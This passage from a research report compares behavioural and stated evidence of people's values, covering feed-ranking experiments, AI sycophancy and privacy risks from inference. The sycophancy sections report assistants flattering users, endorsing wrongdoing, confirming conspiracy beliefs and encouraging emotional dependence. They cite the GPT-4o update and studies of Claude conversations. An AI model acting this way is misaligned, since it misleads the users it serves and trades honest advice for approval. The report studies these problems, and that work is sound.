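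When users wanted to see two posts equally, Facebook ranked the one by someone of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. In a similar audit of Hindus and Muslims, with about 200 users in India, the gap was 1.11 places. Users' own ratings showed little favouritism in either country. A feed that followed the ratings would therefore have ranked friends from other groups higher than Facebook did.

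Agan and colleagues think Facebook's algorithm learned the bias from quick, automatic reactions. They detected no bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which are learned from a choice users say they make more carefully. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the audit as a real case of the mistake their smart pantry makes.

Three other percentages from the audit seem to support the same conclusion. Posts by people of the user's own race made up 44.7% of the posts that American users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of those that about 100 users had recently reacted to or commented on. However, the three percentages may not have the same base, because elsewhere in the paper the own-race share of all recorded posts by people is 60%. The gap of 1.19 places doesn't depend on these percentages.

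The researchers tested the effect of hurry directly by asking 981 people to choose films from recommendations that carried randomly assigned names. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own race or gender. Among people given less time and a fast countdown clock, the difference was 3.1 points. But when 753 white men did the same task, neither the hurried nor the unhurried group showed a statistically significant preference. Agan (2025), in the registry entry *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger test with 1,600 white men. Until there are results, the evidence that hurry makes people more biased is mixed.

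Another possible problem is that the Facebook users gave their ratings to an interviewer who could see each post and its author, which may have led them to hide a bias. Agan and colleagues doubt this. The users didn't know the study was about race, none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it, and hiding a preference would have meant keeping a running tally over dozens of posts. But a user could have rated posts by friends from another group slightly more generously without keeping a tally.

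The researchers also argue that the same politeness should have distorted their results for friend suggestions, where they found no bias. However, they asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to see that person. Users have less reason to be polite about familiarity.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the two audits differ because people favour their own political side partly on purpose, not just automatically. This is plausible, since a reader may reject what a political tweet argues for, whereas a friend's race has little to do with whether her holiday photos are interesting. But the presence of an interviewer may also explain some of the difference. The Facebook users spoke to a person, while the Twitter users answered an online questionnaire, and most people would find it more embarrassing to favour their own race than their own party. Researchers could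 test this by asking the same people about both kinds of group, with and without an interviewer.

### What people "actually" and "ideally" want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders and tested them on people, whereas neither audit gave anyone a new feed. They first showed 898 participants posts about 52 news articles and asked two questions about each article: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models on the answers to predict both preferences for new people.

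Another 6,488 people looked at 42 of the posts and marked how inclined they were to read each article now or save it for later. The models used these ratings to predict which of the ten remaining articles each person would "actually" most want to read and which they would "ideally" most want to read. One group received the predicted "actual" choice, another the predicted "ideal" choice, and a third a random article. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

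The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the "actual" and "ideal" recommendations differed. If the three groups were the same size, the two models agreed for roughly four in ten people. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one, but everybody then had to read the recommended article and give their reactions. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

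| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

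Each recommender does better on some measures, and Khambatta and colleagues accept that targeting ideal preferences is "not a strictly dominant approach". People also said they enjoyed the "actual" articles more, so the conflict isn't simply between behaviour and words.

How to interpret the result therefore depends on what participants meant by "better off". If they were judging everything that mattered to them, including their enjoyment, the "ideal" article was better for them overall. But some may have meant "better informed", in which case finance tips would score well even with someone who, all things considered, would rather have spent five minutes on the scandal. The "ideal" group's higher scores for time well spent and for willingness to use the service again favour the broader meaning, though the difference in willingness is small. Even the "ideal" group's average score for feeling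 better off was slightly below the middle of the scale.

The researchers trained both models to predict survey answers, so the experiment did not compare clicks with stated preferences. The two survey questions differed mainly in one word. People seem to have known the difference between what would tempt them and what they would like to read, since they chose the "actual" articles more often. This suggests that developers who want to learn about conflicts between the two can ask people about both.

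The "ideal" answers were still not very reflective. People gave them article by article, with no time set aside to think, and the capital letters may have prompted them to describe an admirable version of themselves. Participants in the main experiment had less opportunity to do this, because the models inferred their ideals from which articles they wanted to read or save. But they read only one article each, and the 19% more that the "ideal" group said it would pay for the service was hypothetical. The experiment supports using ideal preferences as evidence of what people will later be glad to have read, but it doesn't show whether a feed should give that more weight than their enjoyment.

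### When engagement falls

In summer 2022, four researchers studied what happens on real platforms when a feed becomes less engaging. One of them describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The team recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension for six weeks. For a random group, the extension hid posts and comments that a scoring program predicted at least two in ten people would consider rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

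These users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. Across all three platforms, a combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Users made up for some of this by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote.

The researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to check whether users wanted the toxic posts back, as a company that equated engagement with satisfaction would have concluded. They varied how toxic the posts were, measured whether people clicked to see the comments, and asked how much money people would want for a later task reading similar posts. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click, but the effect on the amount of money they wanted was mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure.

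The price is a useful addition to clicks and general statements of values because participants had to judge the whole experience of reading such posts and say how much they would want to be paid to do it again. If someone clicks more on a kind of post but also wants more money to read it, curiosity explains the clicks better than enjoyment does. The mixed result also counts against assuming that people are always better off without toxic posts. Neither measure was strictly private, since the participants knew they were in a study, but keeping up an act while browsing for six weeks would be hard.

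Longer breaks can also show whether people are using a site out of habit. Morewedge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. After the break, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before and reported higher well-being. The drop in use is consistent with what they reported, which suggests that their use after the break was a more reliable guide to what they wanted than their earlier use.

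A feed can be less engaging without being less enjoyable. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", made toxic posts and people who post very often less prominent, and favoured constructive posts.

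Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (May 2026) reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. So a feed can sometimes avoid the loss of enjoyment that Khambatta and colleagues found, at least on a platform whose users lean left.

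However, the researchers chose the diversified feed's aims themselves rather than following users' stated preferences. Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the team wasn't "making any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and only wanted to reduce the influence of politically extreme users. But according to Northwestern University, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear, which does seem to be a decision about content. It may well have been a good one. The experiment shows that users can enjoy a feed whose standards they didn't set, which helps to answer the worry that such a feed would drive people away. It provides much less evidence on whether users' clicks or their words better reflect what they value.

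### Arranging a feed for somebody else

People can also express their values by designing a whole feed instead of rating one post at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design one. They collected the data in October and December 2024 and posted the paper in April 2026.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts, half of them from low-quality sources such as conspiracy sites, and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but didn't engage with them more.

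The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out people who didn't have one. They excluded only four of the 38 otherwise eligible people for this reason, but that isn't strong evidence of a widespread gap, because the criterion was easy to meet. Someone had a gap if they engaged with low-quality content after giving that category no more than one coin. If each post counted as its own category, an even split would have been 1.25 coins, so giving one coin was hardly a rejection. People who react to a post also may not want more like it. One participant complained that liking a single conspiracy post had brought a flood of them.

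In an interview over Zoom, each participant then picked one of three invented young people: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative. They said what values should guide that person's feed and arranged posts from a set of 15 accordingly. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

Participants put more trustworthy sources near the top and found their own feeds more satisfying. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. But the engagement ranking reflected the general public's behaviour on Facebook, so the comparison doesn't show what a feed trained on the participants' own clicks would have looked like.

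The feeds participants arranged were also about as politically balanced as the engagement ranking. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia take this as a sign that following stated preferences needn't trap people among those who agree with them, a risk suggested by the simulated Twitter feeds. But these participants were deciding what somebody else should see, and explaining their decisions to an interviewer as they went, whereas the Twitter users were saying what they wanted to read themselves.

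The researchers used invented people partly to reduce social pressure, since nobody had to defend their own habits. This probably helped, but it also meant that participants were judging what someone else should see, not what they wanted to see themselves. The reader of humiliating posts could arrange a kind and accurate feed for a stranger, explain it sincerely, and then go back to reading humiliating posts. His arrangement would be poor evidence of what he wants to read tonight but better evidence of the standard he thinks feeds should meet, much as the views of Sagoff's students about the ski resort differed from their holiday plans. The study is more useful for deciding what feeds should aim for than for measuring preferences, though 20 people are far too few to settle that question.

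### Feeds that change their users

Feeds may shape users' preferences, but all of these comparisons treat those preferences as existing before the feed does. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect on hostility between political sides, so the effect of a feed may depend on the platform or on which attitudes researchers measure.

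If a feed can change people's opinions, a close match between what it shows them and what they later endorse doesn't prove that it learned their values, because it may have shaped some of those values. Asking people more carefully wouldn't remove this problem, since they could honestly endorse, even after reflection, an opinion they got from the feed.

A feed can also change what people believe about one another. According to Northwestern University, Bluesky users with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile towards political opponents, and underestimated how inappropriate others considered toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. Most men in Riyadh similarly misjudged their neighbours' views about women working. People who wrongly think that others tolerate abuse may stop objecting to it in public. An AI that then learned from their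 public statements would pick up a misunderstanding that the feed had helped to create.

Long use also makes it hard to interpret what people say about algorithms in general. In September 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

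The overall figures seem to support the common view that people put up with algorithmic feeds they don't want, but the heaviest users are more likely than others to endorse the kind of feed a developer would choose from engagement data. A poll counts each person once, while somebody who spends four hours a day on a site produces far more clicks than somebody who visits for ten minutes. Some of the apparent conflict between behaviour and endorsement could therefore be a disagreement between heavy users, who produce most of the behavioural data, and everyone else.

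There are several possible reasons why heavy users like algorithmic feeds more. People who already like these feeds may spend more time on social media. Heavy users may have learned from experience that the algorithm finds things they enjoy, in which case their preference is better informed than other people's. They may also have got used to the algorithm, or be defending a habit. A short poll question can't distinguish between these explanations, and respondents probably gave it little thought, even if they answered in private.

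An experiment like the one on X could help if the researchers asked participants at the end which feed they wanted to keep. If people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithmic feed were more likely to choose it, the reason couldn't just be that its fans use social media more. It would still be unclear whether they had discovered something they liked or had only become used to it. To find out, the researchers could give them a few weeks with the chronological feed and then ask again.

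## Immediate approval and later judgement in AI assistants

Suppose a woman leaves her sister out of a birthday dinner and asks a chat assistant that night whether she was wrong. The assistant replies that she was right to protect her peace of mind, and she taps the thumbs-up button. A month later, she wishes she had apologised.

A user might give an AI assistant's advice a thumbs-up. This expresses approval, and nobody she knows will see it, so it counts as private endorsement. But it takes only a click, and she gives it before she can see how the advice turns out. It is also unclear what she approves of, since she may think the advice is sound, or it may just have made her feel better.

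### From a rating to a target

An assistant trained on ratings learns to write answers that get high scores. The score usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

The weights matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert reviewers give an honest answer to the woman 0.8 out of 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while 60% of users would approve of the honest answer and 90% of the flattering one. If w is the weight on users' approval, then:

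score = (1 − w) × expert rating + w × user approval

When w is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.66. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.70. The order changes at w = 0.4, even though people's opinions of the two answers stay the same.

A single thumbs-up is weak evidence of an answer's quality. But when ratings are part of the score a model is trained to maximise, the model learns to give whatever answers users approve of in the moment.

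### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users instead of being honest or giving good advice "sycophancy".

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The company had made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together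 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between pairs of answers and use of the model suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

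By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seemed happy.

The case is good evidence that early approval can mislead a company, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither report describes a version trained with every change except the ratings. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend.

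Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, goes further in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is plausible when the user is rating broken code, but after a personal conversation, a thumbs-down may just mean that the user didn't like hearing the truth.

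### Ratings and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used Claude itself to classify the conversations, and over 95% of its classifications were within one severity level of a human's.

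The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation might leave users with false beliefs, let the AI make their moral judgements, or hand it decisions that should reflect their own values. In one severe pattern, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. In another, users asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word.

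Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This was true across subject areas, so generous ratings for relationship advice can't fully explain it.

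Ratings were substantially below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The classifier used expressions of regret to find these conversations, so the apparent shift from approval to regret is partly a product of the method. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of these users went on believing it, and later judgement can correct an early rating only if the person finds out what was wrong.

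In the main sample, 0.018% of conversations (about 270) showed signs that users had acted against their values, and 0.048% (about 720) showed signs that they had adopted false beliefs. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers could see regret only if the user came back to the same conversation to express it. They also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different answer.

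Training on human preferences doesn't have to make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so the model didn't show the bias found in the raw ratings, but it didn't make disempowering answers less common either.

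### Flattering advice

Experiments can show how flattery affects people, which records of conversations can't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, and found that they did so 49% more often than humans. When given Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In an example reported by the technology site The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

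The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right, with flattery | Willingness to make amends, with flattery |
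|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about 1 point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who got them in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. The tone and the label did not significantly change the effects on people's judgement.

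The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism. Their 2025 preprint reports that they instructed one live-chat model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The gap between the two groups could therefore come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as support.

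Some participants in the live chat may also have been correct to feel more confident, because the researchers asked for ambiguous disputes and nobody established who had been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement, because outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. Their study had 1,099 participants. After one conversation about a conflict, flattery from the AI had made them no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's perspective. This limits what anyone can conclude from the earlier experiments but doesn't contradict them, because Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, namely how right people felt and whether they would make amends. The two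 teams share two members, so this isn't a fully independent check.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University challenged the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble ordinary social life. Cheng and colleagues replied that outsiders with no stake in a dispute are a reasonable standard for a system that people often see as neutral. They accepted that close friends might have been more or less supportive. Which comparison suits the woman with the sister depends largely on whether she wanted an impartial judgement or a friend's response.

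People seem to prefer a flattering AI when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs and pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering AI, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another of the team's studies, people said that they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. People's stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to which AI they would choose.

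### Liking it less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek relationships to different degrees. The most relationship-seeking version was warm and talked about itself, while the least was cold and formal.

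In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the formal ones. A company that relied on first impressions would have greatly overestimated the long-term appeal of warmth, although people still found the warm versions more engaging after four weeks.

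The researchers separate liking from wanting because people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They measured wanting mainly by how sad participants felt when conversations ended. The relationship-seeking versions raised this sadness by 6 points on average, and also made people 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. For 23% of all participants, wanting increased while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a formal one.

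This resembles the conflict between impulse and judgement in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, but sadness is a rough measure of wanting. It rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, and people also feel sad at the end of a good holiday. The more troubling result is that, after a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no discernible difference to people's emotional or social health.

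The closest study to a replication only partly supports this. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found no wider benefits from a flattering AI. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. However, they felt that the AI understood them better as the weeks passed, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less and less understood. The results may differ because Ibrahim and colleagues studied flattery and Kirk and colleagues studied relationship-seeking.

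Considered judgements can be mixed too. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The participants said the relationships had improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills. They also said the relationships felt like a drug they couldn't quit and left them less interested in romance with people. Someone who sincerely believes all of this may have no overall judgement for a developer to follow.

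### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents that describe how their assistants should behave, and developers often use such documents in training.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should avoid flattery and shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude's target includes an idealized preference. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their programming.

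The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has similar aims. The assistant shouldn't flatter users or change its position just to agree with them, and it should support their ties to other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. The assistant has to guess what those goals are, but the user is free to reject the guess.

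Aims like these don't guarantee that a model will behave accordingly. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. In May 2026, Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude had been sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

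### Who decides what users would endorse

The woman approved of the answer she got. If a company trains its assistant to answer differently because she would prefer that on reflection, it is relying on a preference nobody has observed. Its staff may think families should stay together and assume she would agree if she thought clearly. People tend to see their own values in other people's "true selves", and a company that made this mistake could pass one view of family life on to millions of users.

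Sharma and colleagues share some of this worry. They argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgements "risks disempowering them", however good its intentions. But their classification also depends on a value judgement. They classify a conversation as free of risk if the assistant helps users clarify their own values, and as riskier if users regularly ask it for moral verdicts. Someone who thinks it wise to take moral advice from an authority might not accept that standard. The researchers do say that deferring to others isn't bad in itself, and that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer.

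One reply to the charge of paternalism is that following the ratings isn't neutral either. OpenAI chose whether to use thumbs-up data and how much it should count, and users didn't choose how their ratings would affect everyone else's answers. A company therefore can't avoid influencing its users, but some kinds of influence may still be unacceptable.

A better reply is that flattery often fails to give users what they asked for. The woman, for example, asked whether she was wrong. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had more effect on those who saw their adviser as objective. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice flattery as it happens. A company can conclude that people who ask for an honest opinion should get one without having a theory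 of anyone's ideal self.

Companies could also ask users again later, which would replace their first reaction with a judgement that is still their own. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later question would reveal the woman's regret, but only because she changed her mind. If the assistant had convinced her that her sister deserved it, she might still approve a month later, and a second thumbs-up would make the bad advice look even better.

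Letting users choose an assistant's personality avoids some of this guesswork, and OpenAI has promised more such options. This is reasonable for adults who know what they are choosing. But people may choose on first impressions, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that using a warm AI makes people want more warmth.

The objection is most serious when an assistant steers people without telling them, or refuses to help with a decision that is theirs to make. It has much less force against an assistant that gives an honest opinion and then does what the user asks. Such an assistant could tell the woman that her sister was probably hurt, and still help her write whichever message she decides to send. If she says she knows all this and only wants comfort tonight, the assistant can comfort her without telling her that she was right. Sharma and colleagues think a user's immediate safety should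 come first in an acute crisis.

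## The ethics of inferring values from private data

A diary may be the best evidence of what its owner thinks, but that doesn't give other people the right to read it. The same could be true of browsing histories and conversations with AI assistants. Even if private behaviour were the most reliable guide to people's values, a company would still have to justify using it.

Learning values from private data involves collecting the data, inferring something the person never stated, and acting on the inference. For example, a site might record that a reader of humiliating posts opened a thread at midnight, conclude that he is lonely or enjoys cruelty, and then show him more such threads, hide them, or let an advertiser reach him.

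A website user can hardly object to the site registering his click, since it couldn't open the page otherwise. He might object strongly to a file that describes him as cruel, even if nobody used it. A harmless inference can also lead to a wrongful act. Researchers at the site who are studying why people stay up late might work out that he is lonely, and a sales team might then use this to sell him a dating subscription at one in the morning.

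### What models can infer

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict traits they might not have wanted to reveal. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, and given a Democrat and a Republican, 85% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

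The 88% is not the share of men the model classifies correctly. A model with this score might correctly flag 80% of gay men and wrongly flag 20% of straight men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so among 1,000 men, it would flag 34 of the 43 who are gay and 191 of the 957 who are straight. About 85% of the men it flagged would be straight.

That model needed data from thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew, but anyone can now ask a language model to guess such traits from ordinary text. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users described themselves, then had the open model Llama-3.3-70B guess the users' traits from the rest. For *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment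 from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Democrats or Republicans from their comments on non-political subjects.

Both teams report F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's guesses are right with how many members of each group it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Study | Trait | F1 score | Score for simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
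| Zaman and Garimella | Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Zaman and Garimella | Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Zaman and Garimella | Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Lee and colleagues | Political party | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some of these scores probably overstate what the models can infer. Zaman and Garimella's filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so users may still have mentioned where they lived. Lee and colleagues chose Reddit users who were popular in partisan forums, whose politics may be easier to detect than most people's. But both teams used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

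Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It identified only half of the women, often because it associated technical questions with men, and it correctly identified no users aged 45 or over. A system that inferred people's values the same way would treat a middle-aged woman who writes software as if she were a young man.

Assistants can also give away what they have inferred. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the records of invented users and had them answer routine messages. For example, if the records pointed to diabetes, an assistant booking a hotel might reveal the illness without naming it, by asking for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The researchers counted leaks only on tasks the assistant could complete without revealing the trait.

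When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive trait in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model that saw only the incoming message and the replies could infer the trait in 16% to 25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted lucky guesses. A case counted if that model could identify the trait within three guesses from any of five replies, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

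A wrong inference about a person's values is harder to detect, and harder for that person to disprove, than a wrong guess about their country or party, because there is no known answer to check it against.

### Consent to an unknown inference

People who accept a site's terms can only agree to uses of their data that they could reasonably expect. Nobody who liked a page about curly fries in 2012 could have expected that like to count as evidence of intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even friends could make such predictions without anyone's consent or knowledge. Even people who choose not to mention something about themselves can't easily avoid giving clues about it.

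Chat assistants add to the problem. *Beyond PII*, a study of how users try to estimate what AI can infer about them, cites research suggesting that persuasive, humanlike chatbots lead people to disclose more than they intend. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages they collected. People also tell assistants about others who have not consented, as when the woman in the previous section describes her birthday dinner and reveals information about her sister.

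A company could ask for consent again after inferring someone's values, but by then it has already made the inference. Zhao and colleagues used a more respectful method on a small scale. Participants installed a program that took screenshots of their computer use for at least four days, and could then read what it had inferred about their motives and say where it was wrong. This would suit a personal assistant that someone chooses to install, but most users of a feed would probably click "accept" without reading the inferences.

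### Information in the wrong setting

Besides asking whether people consented to a use of their information, we can ask whether it fits the setting in which they shared it. In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow according to the norms of that setting. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer, although the information is the same and she signed no contract about either.

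The theory explains why "we already had the data" is a poor defence. The reader gave the site his clicks so that it could show him pages. Using them to judge his character moves them into a different setting, even if they never leave the company's computers. The theory also explains what is wrong in the hotel example, where a work contact learns about a health condition that the booking didn't require anyone to reveal.

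However, new services don't have settled norms. Some people treat an assistant like a search engine and others treat it like a therapist, and these uses suggest very different rules. Established norms can also be bad. In the town with the discriminatory norm, landlords might customarily tell each other which families to avoid. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a flow of information serves the values and purposes of its setting, but people can disagree about that too.

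Violating privacy norms to learn people's values seems odd, because those norms are among the values people openly affirm. Defenders of behavioural evidence could reply that people who say they value privacy give it up for very little. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported in 2017 that students in an experiment at MIT became much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered free pizza.

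This is the report's original conflict between behaviour and endorsement, applied to privacy. The students' choice to give up privacy for pizza doesn't resolve it, because the privacy was other people's and a quick choice made for lunch is not the best guide to what the students would want on reflection.

### Exposure and manipulation

What a company infers from private data can do serious harm if the wrong people see it. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then sent them offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins might be welcome in some homes but could endanger an unmarried woman in others, even if the prediction were wrong.

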